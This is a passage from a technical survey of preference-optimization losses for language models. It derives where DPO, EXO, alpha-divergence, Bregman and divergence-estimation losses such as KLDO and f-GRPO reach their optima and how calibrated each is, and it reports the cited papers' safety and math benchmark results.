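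The comparison is weak evidence about a fixed reward-tilted target, because this method uses the previous policy as its reference, so the target changes every round. Values of $\alpha$ below about 0.3 consistently made the policy's entropy collapse without clear gains in reward, although Han and colleagues got their best results on fixed pairs at 0.1. Wang's explanation is that the target was already sharply peaked on the few correct responses. Unlike training on a fixed dataset, online training also uses the policy's own responses as data for the next round, so a loss of variety in the policy reduces the variety of the data.

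## How each divergence affects calibration

A policy is calibrated on a pair of responses if its model preference probability $s$ equals the fraction $p$ of people who prefer the first response to the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that is calibrated on every pair is the reward-tilted target for the chosen $\beta$. A loss with its minimum at a value of $s$ other than $p$ therefore leads to a different policy, however much data the developer collects. Of the losses derived so far, only the DPO loss is calibrated on hard labels. At the usual small values of $\varepsilon$, the others make the policy more confident than the label frequencies justify.

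### Where each loss has its minimum

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and each record contains only the winner. Let $\ell(s)$ be the loss on a record that the first response wins. A record that the second response wins then has the loss $\ell(1-s)$, and the average is $p\,\ell(s)+(1-p)\,\ell(1-s)$. At its minimum,

$$p\,\ell'(s)=(1-p)\,\ell'(1-s).$$

For DPO, $\ell'(s)=-1/s$, and the condition gives $s=p$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) states the same result in terms of the margin, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ at the optimum. For the alpha loss in the limit of small $\varepsilon$, $\ell'(s)=-s^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, so

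$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For EXO, the average loss is $s\log s+(1-s)\log(1-s)-(2p-1)\,s\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ plus a constant, and its minimum is at

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=(2p-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon loss has $\ell'(s)=\log\frac{s}{1+s}$, and the resulting equation for $s$ has no closed-form solution. The table gives the optimum when 70 percent of people prefer the first response.

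| Loss | Best $s$ at $p=0.7$ |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon, $\varepsilon\to0$ | 0.82 |
| Squared Hellinger, $\varepsilon\to0$ | 0.84 |
| Jeffreys, $\varepsilon=0.001$ | 0.84 |
| EXO, $\varepsilon=0.001$ | 0.94 |
| EXO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.71 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ | 0.94 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$, $\varepsilon\to0$ | 0.9998 |

The gradient weights explain the pattern. Under DPO, a minority record at margin $m$ has $e^m$ times the weight of a majority record, which offsets its rarity exactly when $s=p$. Under the alpha loss, it has only $e^{\alpha m}$ times the weight, so the two sides balance at a margin $1/\alpha$ times as large.

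Ji and colleagues introduced $\varepsilon$ only to keep the KL divergence finite, but in EXO it also determines how confident the policy becomes. EXO is calibrated for nearly even preferences when $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=2$, or $\varepsilon \approx 0.12$. With that setting, the policy understates strong preferences, so that a true probability of 0.88 becomes 0.82.

The choice of divergence matters here because the labels are hard. With exact soft labels, all of these losses have their minimum at $s=p$. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) comes close to using such labels by deriving a target probability for each pair from the difference in quality between the two responses.

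Even DPO matches only the frequency in the dataset. If annotators or software flip 10 percent of the labels at random, a true preference of 0.70 appears as 0.66, which becomes DPO's optimum. An overconfident loss could offset this error. At $p=0.7$, an $\alpha$ of 0.78 would restore the correct value, but at $p=0.88$ it would take 0.71, so no single setting works for all pairs.

### Alpha as a change of beta

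Written out in log-ratios, the optimum of the alpha loss in the small-$\varepsilon$ limit is

$$\alpha\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The alpha loss has the same condition as DPO, but with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. With enough labels per pair and a flexible enough policy, it leads to a reward-tilted target with a smaller $\beta$ than the developer specified.

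In the example with responses A, B and C, setting $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ produces the target for $\beta=0.5$. The probability of C rises from 0.53 to 0.80, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.32 to 0.92 nats. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ instead produces the target for $\beta=0.1$, which places almost all the probability on C.

A finite $\varepsilon$ weakens the effect. The exact optimum is

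$$m=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{p(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}+(1-p)\varepsilon^{\alpha}}{p\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}+(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the margins for B over A and C over A are 1.86 and 3.59, close to the limiting values of 2 and 4. At $\alpha=0.1$ they are 3.10 and 5.17, far below the limits of 10 and 20. Han and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ with a coefficient of 0.5 in the margin. For a preference probability of 0.7, this setting has the same optimum as DPO with $\beta=0.16$, while the limiting formula would give $\beta=0.05$.

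A sweep over $\alpha$ at fixed $\beta$ therefore also changes how far the policy should move from the reference model. Han and colleagues interpret their sweep as a controlled shift between mode-seeking and mode-covering behavior, but some of the change in their results could come from the lower effective $\beta$. Separating the two effects would require comparing against DPO at several values of $\beta$.

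One can also question whether calibration is the right goal. According to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO trained on soft labels fits the data distribution accurately but can have its mode in a low-reward region, while DPO with hard labels can put probability on high-reward responses. In the example, the calibrated policy at $\beta=3$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, so A is the most common response despite having the lowest reward. An alpha loss with $\alpha=0.5$ would make C the most common, at 0.41. But DPO at $\beta=1.5$ gives exactly the same policy and also the right preference probabilities, so a developer who wants a stronger tilt toward reward can lower $\beta$ without giving up calibration.

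### Three or more responses

The optimum for a single pair is useful only if one policy can reach the optimum for all pairs at once. For any policy, the margin of C over A equals the margin of C over B plus the margin of B over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true log-odds add in the same way. In the small-$\varepsilon$ limit, the alpha loss multiplies all the log-odds by $1/\alpha$, so the sums still hold.

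EXO's optimum depends on $2p-1$, which is not additive. The table gives the best margins for the example, with $\varepsilon=0.001$ for EXO and the small-$\varepsilon$ limit for the other two losses.

| Loss | B over A | C over B | Sum | Best margin for C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.5$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| EXO | 3.19 | 3.19 | 6.38 | 5.26 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.82 | 1.82 | 3.63 | 5.13 |

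No policy can satisfy all three EXO conditions, so the trained policy is a compromise. If the three pairs are equally frequent, the average loss is lowest when the margins are 3.14 for each neighboring pair and 6.29 for C over A. The margins for the neighboring pairs are close to the values that satisfy their conditions because EXO gives very little weight to a pair with a large margin. The resulting policy answers C 94 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.33 nats, about four times that of the target.

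In general, a continuous rule that turns reward differences into margins can preserve all such sums only if it multiplies every difference by the same constant. A loss that depends on a single pair therefore has consistent optima for all Bradley–Terry rewards only if its best margin is a constant multiple of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. DPO satisfies this condition with a constant of 1, and the alpha limit satisfies it with $1/\alpha$. EXO, Jensen–Shannon, and the alpha loss at a finite $\varepsilon$ do not satisfy it for any constant.

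### Pairs with a single label

A pair with a single label has a recorded frequency of 1, so DPO's loss on it has no minimum. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the same problem for pairs on which all annotators agree, and links it to overconfidence and overfitting. EXO's best margin is finite, at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 6.9 when $\varepsilon=0.001$. This cap could act as a regularizer that DPO lacks.

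But the cap comes from the smoothed labels, and DPO can have it too. Smoothed DPO is known as conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) attributes to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell. With repeated labels its optimum is

$$s=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.001$, it has the same cap of 6.9 but moves a preference of 0.7 only to 0.6996. EXO with the same $\varepsilon$ moves the same preference to 0.94.

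The cap is also very loose. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 6.9 allows training to change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of $10^{30}$. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor is still a million. EXO at first widens the margin on single-label pairs faster than DPO does, because its gradient weight is larger until the margin reaches 5.9, or 3.3 if both losses are first scaled to the same starting weight. If the margin grows at a rate equal to the unscaled weight, it goes from 0 to 5 in 58 units of time under EXO and 152 under DPO. In a short training run, EXO is therefore likely to produce larger margins despite its cap.

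EXO restrains very one-sided pairs relative to close ones. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, its optimum for nearly even preferences matches DPO's with $\beta$ divided by 3.5. The divisor falls to 2.5 at $p=0.9$ and 1.5 at $p=0.99$. *Margin Adaptive DPO* cites earlier work that similarly recommends a high $\beta$ for easy pairs and a low one for hard pairs. To get this variation from EXO without optimizing every pair more aggressively than DPO does, a developer would have to raise $\beta$ or $\varepsilon$ considerably.

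IPO, a method designed to prevent DPO's overfitting, uses the squared loss $(m-c)^2$ on the margin $m$, with $c$ fixed. Averaged over both outcomes, this loss is smallest at $m=(2p-1)c$, which is EXO's formula with $c$ in place of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The two methods still weigh conflicting pairs differently, because the squared loss does not down-weight pairs with large margins.

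The direct evidence for uniform smoothing is discouraging. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* trained Gemma-7B with conservative DPO and found that it did worse on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, than the paper's own method, which sets a separate target for each pair. The paper also reports signs that ordinary DPO was overfitting in the third pass over the data. Han and colleagues trained for only one pass in their comparison of divergences, so a cap had less overfitting to prevent. Smoothing also cannot correct wrong labels. With 10 percent of labels flipped, smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ moves the optimum from 0.66 to 0.63, further from the true 0.70.

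### Bregman preference optimization

Kim and colleagues, in work presented at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, designed a family of losses that all keep DPO's target. They start from ratios instead of divergences between whole distributions. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the data ratio and the model ratio are

$$R_{\mathrm{data}}=\frac{p(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)},\qquad R_\theta=e^{-m}=\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

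If the two ratios agree for every pair, the policy is the reward-tilted target. Kim and colleagues measure the gap between them with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $h$, this is the amount by which $h(R_{\mathrm{data}})$ exceeds the value predicted by the tangent to $h$ at $R_\theta$:

$$h(R_{\mathrm{data}})-h(R_\theta)-h'(R_\theta)(R_{\mathrm{data}}-R_\theta).$$

They prove that, for any valid $h$ and a sufficiently flexible policy, the average of this divergence over the data is lowest at DPO's target.

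The difficulty is that nobody knows $R_{\mathrm{data}}$, since the dataset contains outcomes and not probabilities. A second theorem removes it. In the average over records, the term $h'(R_\theta)R_{\mathrm{data}}$ is multiplied by the probability that $y_w$ wins. That product contains the probability that $y_l$ wins, so the term is an average over records with the opposite outcome. Exchanging the names of the two responses turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$, and the loss for a record becomes

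$$h'(R_\theta)R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta).$$

It differs from the Bregman divergence, on average, only by a constant. Calibration also follows directly. For a pair with preference frequency $p$, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $R$ is

$$\big(pR-(1-p)\big)\left(h''(R)+\frac{h''(1/R)}{R^3}\right).$$

The second factor is positive, so the only minimum is at $R=(1-p)/p$, where $s=p$. The choice of $h$ affects how training reaches the target and, if the policy cannot represent the target, which approximation it produces instead. The function $h(R)=\tfrac12\big(R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)\big)$ gives the DPO loss.

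Their preferred version, scaled Basu's power divergence, has a parameter $\lambda$ and the loss

$$\frac{R_\theta^{\lambda+1}}{4(\lambda+1)}-\frac{R_\theta^{-\lambda}}{4\lambda}.$$

The scaling does not change the optimum. At $\lambda=-0.5$ the loss simplifies to $e^{-m/2}$, the exponential loss used in boosting, a method for combining weak classifiers.

The proofs assume that every preference probability is positive, but when a pair has only one label, one of its two recorded frequencies is zero. For such a pair, the loss with $\lambda=1$ falls without bound as the margin grows, and its gradient increases exponentially. Kim and colleagues report large gradients when the ratio $R_\theta$ becomes too small, so in their dialogue experiments they keep it from falling below 0.01. With this floor, the loss stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 4.6. Unlike EXO's cap, the floor changes the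 optimum for pairs with repeated labels only when more than 99 percent of people agree.

Kim and colleagues also combine their losses with other definitions of the model ratio, but the theorem that removes $R_{\mathrm{data}}$ holds only if swapping the responses inverts the ratio. SimPO's fixed $\gamma$ breaks this symmetry, so the theorem does not cover their combination with SimPO.

### The criticism of f-PO

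Kim and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that f-PO cannot be both simple and guaranteed to reach the target. The guaranteed version needs a learned reward model and estimates of two normalizers. The pairwise version needs neither, but they argue that its optimum depends on $f$.

They support the argument with the Jeffreys divergence, but their derivation contains two errors. First, they use $f(s)$ as the pairwise loss and omit the term $\varepsilon f\big(\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}\big)$, which vanishes as $\varepsilon \to 0$ for the forward KL but not for the other divergences in the table below. Second, they rewrite the Jeffreys loss as $-\log s^{1-s}$, treat $s^{1-s}$ as the probability of the observed outcome, and conclude that the optimum satisfies $s^{1-s}=p$. These expressions are not probabilities, because they do not sum to one over the two outcomes. At $s=0.5$, each is 0.71.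 For $p=0.7$, their condition gives $s=0.49$, but their loss is minimized at $s=0.62$.

The omitted term reverses the direction of the miscalibration.

| Divergence | Best $s$ at $p=0.7$ without the term | With the term, $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Jeffreys | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | 0.44 | 0.94 |

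All the losses except DPO's make the policy underconfident without the term and overconfident with it. Without the term, the reverse KL even makes the policy favor the less popular response. The conclusion that the pairwise loss generally doesn't preserve DPO's target is therefore correct, although the example does not establish it. The alpha loss is a partial exception, because in the small-$\varepsilon$ limit it leads to the reward-tilted target for a smaller $\beta$. The errors do not invalidate the experiments, since Kim and colleagues trained the f-PO baselines with label smoothing at $\varepsilon=0.001$.

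### Squared error is also calibrated

It would be natural to conclude that the forward KL is the only f-divergence that is calibrated on hard labels, but there is a counterexample. Take the generator

$$f(u)=\begin{cases}(1-u)^2 & u<1\\ 0 & u\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

This function is convex and $f(1)=0$. It is flat above one, so it is not strictly convex on both sides of that point, but its divergence is still zero only when the distributions coincide. If the divergence is zero, then $u\ge1$ for every response with positive target probability, and since $u$ averages to one under the target, it must equal one for all of them.

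In the small-$\varepsilon$ limit, the term for the rejected response is zero, because its ratio $(1-s)/\varepsilon$ is far above one. The loss is then the squared error $(1-s)^2$, known in forecasting as the Brier score. The average loss $p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2$ has its minimum at $s=p$. With a finite $\varepsilon$, the minimum is at $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, as for smoothed DPO.

The same loss belongs to the Bregman family, since setting $h(R)=\frac{1}{2(1+R)}$ in the formula of Kim and colleagues gives $(1-s)^2-\tfrac12$. So f-PO and Bregman preference optimization share at least two calibrated losses, the log loss and the squared error. More generally, a decreasing pairwise loss is calibrated when the product $s\,\ell'(s)$ stays the same after replacing $s$ with $1-s$. The product is $-1$ for the log loss and $-2s(1-s)$ for the squared error, and any positive combination of the two losses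 is also calibrated.

Calibration requires only that the ratio between the weights of minority and majority records be $e^m$, so it does not need DPO's strong push on badly misordered pairs. Under squared error, the weight of a record is $2s(1-s)^2$, which at a margin of −5 is 0.013, compared with 0.99 for DPO. Squared error therefore corrects misordered pairs slowly, as EXO does.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places DPO in the general theory of proper losses, which are losses minimized at the true probabilities. Its main theorem is that any strictly increasing function can replace DPO's logistic loss, in combination with a wide range of models of human choice. A proper loss for two outcomes has two parts, one for each outcome, and the theorem guarantees only that the given function is one of those parts. Preference training uses the same function for both outcomes,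 with the responses exchanged, which produces the complete proper loss only if its two parts mirror each other. This is why the Jensen–Shannon loss is not calibrated under the Bradley–Terry model even though it satisfies the theorem's condition.

When annotators pick the best of three or more responses, there is little freedom to choose a calibrated loss. With a hard label on the winner, an f-divergence loss depends only on the probability the policy gives to that response. Zhou and colleagues restate a classical result that, for more than two outcomes, the log loss is the only proper loss of this kind. The classical result requires the loss to be correct for every set of true probabilities. Their version requires this for only one set, which makes the claim too strong, because squared error also gives the right answer when three responses are equally popular.

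In the example, suppose people choose among A, B and C in proportion to $e^r$, so that 9 percent choose A, 24 percent B and 67 percent C. The log loss is lowest when the policy matches these shares. The squared error on the winner is lowest at 0, 27 and 73 percent, so minimizing it would drive the policy to stop producing A. Adding a squared penalty on the probability of each losing response restores calibration, but the loss is then no longer the f-divergence from a hard label.

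## Estimating the divergence between chosen and rejected responses

The losses described so far measure how far the policy or its preference probabilities are from a target. Another group of methods measures the f-divergence between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the dataset. Training estimates this divergence by maximizing a lower bound, which can be written for any f-divergence, and the policy serves as the estimator.

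### A lower bound from test functions

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines. The convex conjugate of a generator $f$,

$$f^*(t)=\sup_{u}\{tu-f(u)\},$$

gives the position of these lines, because the tangent with slope $t$ is $tu-f^*(t)$. Therefore $f(u)\ge tu-f^*(t)$ for every $u$ and $t$, with equality at $t=f'(u)$.

Now take two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a test function $T$, which assigns a number to each response. Setting $u=P(y)/Q(y)$ and $t=T(y)$ and averaging the inequality under $Q$ gives

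$$D_f(P\,\Vert\,Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f^*(T)].$$

The first average is under $P$ because multiplying by the ratio $P/Q$ converts an average under $Q$ into one under $P$. The two sides are equal when $T=f'(P/Q)$, so the divergence is the largest value of the right-hand side over all test functions. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan developed this way of estimating divergences, and Nowozin and colleagues built f-GAN on it. The right-hand side contains only averages, so we can estimate it from samples of the two distributions without knowing their probabilities.

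Applying the bound directly to the policy and the reward-tilted target is difficult because it requires samples from the target, which take a lot of computation to obtain, and an inner maximization, since the best test function changes whenever the policy does. In f-GAN, one network serves as the test function and is trained to raise the bound, while the image generator is trained to lower it. If the test function is poor, the generator can lower the bound without getting closer to its target.

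When the reward is known, neither difficulty arises, but the bound is also unnecessary. The best test function is then $f'(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$, which a developer can compute after estimating $Z$. Go and colleagues use its negative as their pseudo-reward. The f-PO estimator of Han and colleagues does not use the bound either.

### The implicit reward as a test function

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, apply the bound to the distributions of chosen responses, $D^+$, and rejected responses, $D^-$. The dataset supplies samples from both. Neither distribution depends on the policy, so a single maximization is enough. Haldar et al. build the test function from the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

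Because $f^*$ is finite only on a certain range, an increasing link function $g$ first maps the implicit reward into that range. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\left[g(\hat r)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\left[f^*(g(\hat r))\right].$$

Lowering this loss raises the estimate of $D_f(D^+\Vert D^-)$ but does not change the divergence itself. To raise the estimate, the policy has to give chosen responses higher implicit rewards than rejected ones.

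The table lists the terms for several divergences, omitting constants. The KL entries include their arguments because Haldar and colleagues use "KL" for KL(chosen ‖ rejected) and "reverse KL" for KL(rejected ‖ chosen), rather than for divergences between the policy and its target. The Pearson divergence has the generator $(u-1)^2$.

| Divergence | Term for a chosen response | Term for a rejected response |
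|---|---|---|
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | $-\hat r$ | $e^{\hat r-1}$ |
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | $e^{-\hat r}$ | $\hat r$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$ | $-\log\sigma(-\hat r)$ |
| Total variation | $-\sigma(\hat r)$ | $\sigma(\hat r)$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $e^{-\hat r}$ | $e^{\hat r}$ |
| Pearson | $-\hat r$ | $\hat r+\hat r^2/4$ |

Two of these rows correspond to methods that already existed. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived the KTO loss from prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses. With equal weights on both kinds of response and no baseline, this loss is one minus the difference between the average $\sigma(\hat r)$ of chosen responses and that of rejected responses. Its lowest possible value is one minus the total variation distance. Binary classifier optimization (BCO), by Jung and colleagues, trains the policy as a classifier of chosen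 and rejected responses, with the implicit reward as its log-odds. Its lowest possible value is $\log 4$ minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. DPO does not fit the general loss because it subtracts the two implicit rewards before applying the sigmoid. Haldar and colleagues assign it a separate "DPO-induced divergence" in their conference slides.

The KL divergence leads to a new method, KLDO (KL-divergence optimizer). According to a summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* on the site Paper Notes, its loss is

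$$-\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\hat r]+\log\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\left[e^{\hat r}\right].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan form of the KL bound, which has a logarithm in place of the conjugate term $e^{\hat r-1}$. Since $\log z\le z/e$ for $z>0$, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is at least as high as the conjugate one for any test function. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is 0 and the conjugate one is −0.37. Later papers on this approach list the conjugate form under "KL", so results for their KL variant are not results for KLDO.

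The gradient of the logarithm term has the average of $e^{\hat r}$ in its denominator, so estimating that average from a small batch makes the gradient biased. KLDO reduces this bias with a moving average over batches.

### What KLDO achieved on safety

Haldar, Wang and colleagues compared KLDO with three other methods for safety training, using five models of up to 7 billion parameters. According to the Paper Notes summary of their results, KLDO had the best average rank, 1.4, ahead of BCO at 1.6, and DPO was last at 3.8. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the overall robustness scores were 92 for KLDO, 76 for BCO, 42 for KTO and 6 for DPO.

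The individual measurements are less one-sided. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against KLDO, 0.6 percent against BCO and 4.6 percent against DPO. On another set, SALAD, attacks succeeded 45.4 percent of the time against BCO and 49.8 percent against KLDO.

The choice of data had a large effect on KLDO's score. In a compliance–refusal dataset, the chosen responses answer safe prompts and refuse harmful ones. On the Qwen model, KLDO scored 92 with this kind of data and 61 with ordinary preference data. On a Llama 3.2 model, the scores were 95 and 31. For the Qwen model, changing the data made a larger difference than changing the method from BCO to KLDO.

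The paper also offers an explanation for the earlier observation that safety training moves the internal representations of safe and harmful prompts apart. If the chosen response is an answer for safe prompts and a refusal for harmful ones, a policy that separates chosen from rejected responses must implicitly classify the prompt. Across the trained models, greater separation went with fewer successful SALAD attacks (correlation −0.82).

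### The density-ratio optimum

The best test function is $f'(R)$, where $R(x,y)=D^+(x,y)/D^-(x,y)$ is the chosen-to-rejected density ratio. Setting $g(\hat r)=f'(R)$ and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g^{-1}(f'(R))}{\beta}\right).$$

For the Jensen–Shannon divergence and for KL in both directions, $g^{-1}(f'(R))$ is $\log R$, apart from an added constant in the conjugate KL form, so $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}R^{1/\beta}$. Squared Hellinger gives $\tfrac12\log R$, which halves the exponent, as doubling $\beta$ would. Pearson gives $2(R-1)$, so $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2R/\beta}$. Total variation depends only on whether $R$ is above or below one, and its best implicit rewards are plus and minus infinity.

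None of these is the reward-tilted target, because $R$ is not the exponential of the reward. Suppose the reference model writes both responses in each pair independently, and let $w(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats another random response from the reference model. The chosen responses then have the distribution $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}w$, and the rejected ones have $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(1-w)$. Therefore

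$$R(y)=\frac{w(y)}{1-w(y)},$$

the odds that $y$ beats a random response.

In the example with responses A, B and C at $\beta=1$, the win probabilities are 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760, counting a tie between identical responses as half a win. The ratios $R$ are 0.549, 1.322 and 3.162. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities and normalizing gives policy probabilities of 0.211, 0.304 and 0.485, while the reward-tilted target has 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. C and A differ by 1.75 in $\log R$ but by 2 in reward. Averaging over opponents shrinks the difference because C loses some of its comparisons to other good responses, including copies of itself. If every response faced the same fixed opponent, $R$ would be proportional to $e^r$ and the two policies would match.

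In this example, the density-ratio policy's regularized reward is only 0.005 below the optimum of 1.027. At $\beta=0.5$, the policy gives C a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the target.

DPO compares each chosen response with the one it beat, whereas these losses treat the chosen and rejected responses as separate collections. They therefore work when users rate single answers as good or bad, but they cannot account for the quality of the response each answer was compared with. The earlier result for DPO with independently selected chosen and rejected responses was also $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}R^{1/\beta}$, as expected, because the pairing then contains no information. Kim and colleagues use $R$ for a different ratio, the odds within one pair. *DDRO* (2025) uses a Bregman divergence to estimate the ratio of preferred to unpreferred data directly, without needing paired data or assuming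 a model of human preferences.

### A policy cannot always supply the best test function

The formula for the optimum may not give a valid policy, because a test function can take any values in its range while a policy's probabilities must sum to one. In the example, the best test function for the Jensen–Shannon loss requires $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}R$, and these products sum to 1.30. Dividing by 1.30 produces a valid policy but shifts every implicit reward by the same constant, and the result no longer minimizes the loss. The proof in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) assumes that some policy realizes the best test function exactly. If both responses come from the reference model and $\beta\le1$, no policy does so for the Jensen–Shannon loss unless all responses are equally good. The average of $w$ is one half and $w/(1-w)$ is convex, so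 the sum exceeds one whenever the responses differ in quality.

The next table compares the normalized formula with the policy that minimizes each loss in the example at $\beta=1$. Each cell lists the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Loss | Normalized formula | Actual minimum |
|---|---|---|
| KLDO (Donsker–Varadhan) | 0.211, 0.304, 0.485 | 0.211, 0.304, 0.485 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.211, 0.304, 0.485 | 0.251, 0.332, 0.417 |
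| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 0.211, 0.304, 0.485 | 0.260, 0.337, 0.403 |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected), conjugate form | 0.211, 0.304, 0.485 | 0.306, 0.341, 0.353 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.346, 0.322, 0.332 | 0.355, 0.324, 0.320 |
| Pearson | 0.013, 0.036, 0.951 | 0.173, 0.291, 0.536 |
| Total variation | only B and C | 0, 0.355, 0.645 |

KLDO reaches the formula's policy because adding a constant to every implicit reward does not change its loss, but doing so does change the loss in the conjugate form. In the example, the true KL divergence between chosen and rejected responses is 0.233, but the best estimate any policy can achieve with the conjugate form is −0.27. The conjugate loss therefore estimates the divergence poorly, although the policy that minimizes it still ranks the three responses correctly relative to the reference model.

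With many prompts, even KLDO is no longer exact. It takes the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset, so it allows only one constant for all prompts, but each prompt needs its own. KTO and BCO subtract a baseline from the implicit reward. This can help in the same way, but the baseline is also shared across prompts. In DPO, the constant cancels within each pair.

This constraint probably matters less for real datasets of long responses. Each stored response has a tiny probability, so training can multiply it many times over while taking little probability from other responses. But almost every response in these datasets appears only once, as either chosen or rejected, so the two samples do not overlap. The total variation between the samples is then 1, its maximum, and both KL divergences are infinite. The policy can give a meaningful estimate of the divergence only if it generalizes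 across similar responses or training stops early.

### Extension to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labeling responses as chosen or rejected. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces f-GRPO, which treats above-average responses as chosen and below-average ones as rejected, and applies the loss for chosen and rejected responses to them. A hybrid, f-HAL, adds the same loss on an ordinary preference dataset, weighting the preference part by $\lambda$ and the reinforcement-learning part by $1-\lambda$.

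f-GRPO multiplies each response's term by its advantage and a second weight. For above-average responses, this weight is a softmax over the group of the reward minus the response's log-probability. For below-average responses, the reward enters with a minus sign. Subtracting the log-probability corrects for the policy producing some responses more often than others. For long responses, however, the log-probability can overwhelm everything else. If two correct answers have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first. With the formula as written, the policy would train mostly on the least probable response in each group of four.

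The theory behind f-GRPO shows that each round of complete optimization moves all probability to above-average responses, and that repeated rounds lead to the maximum reward. This result depends little on the divergence, because above-average and below-average responses never overlap, so the divergence between them is a constant that depends only on $f$. Haldar, Mei and colleagues give this constant as $\lim_{u\to\infty}f(u)/u$, but by their own definition they should add $f(0)$. For KL(rejected ‖ chosen), their formula gives zero, but the correct value is infinite. The error does not affect the conclusion that repeated rounds lead to the maximum reward.

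In the example, the reference model has an average reward of 0.7, so the first round removes A. If B and C keep their reference proportions, the average becomes 1.4, and the second round removes B. The policy then always answers C, whatever the value of $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, this policy has a lower regularized reward than the reference model. A developer may want the maximum reward when a program checks the answers, but maximizing a learned reward risks over-optimization. Actual training takes small steps and stops long before this limit.

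Haldar, Mei and colleagues tested f-GRPO on math by training Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They evaluated each model on five benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem. For safety, they trained Qwen2.5 base models of the same sizes on compliance–refusal data. They compared the preference loss alone ($\lambda=1$), f-GRPO alone, and an equal mixture of the two. The robustness score, out of 100, averages four measures: resistance to each of two sets of attacks, accuracy at recognizing toxic text, and the separation of safe from harmful prompts inside the model.

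The math column averages each method's rank over the six combinations of model and dataset, where lower is better. The other columns give robustness.

| Divergence | Math rank | 7B, preference loss | 7B, hybrid | 1.5B, preference loss | 1.5B, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 3.4 | 80.6 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| Pearson | 3.6 | 84.0 | 76.6 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| Total variation | 4.3 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 58.3 |
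| Squared Hellinger | 3.9 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 55.8 |
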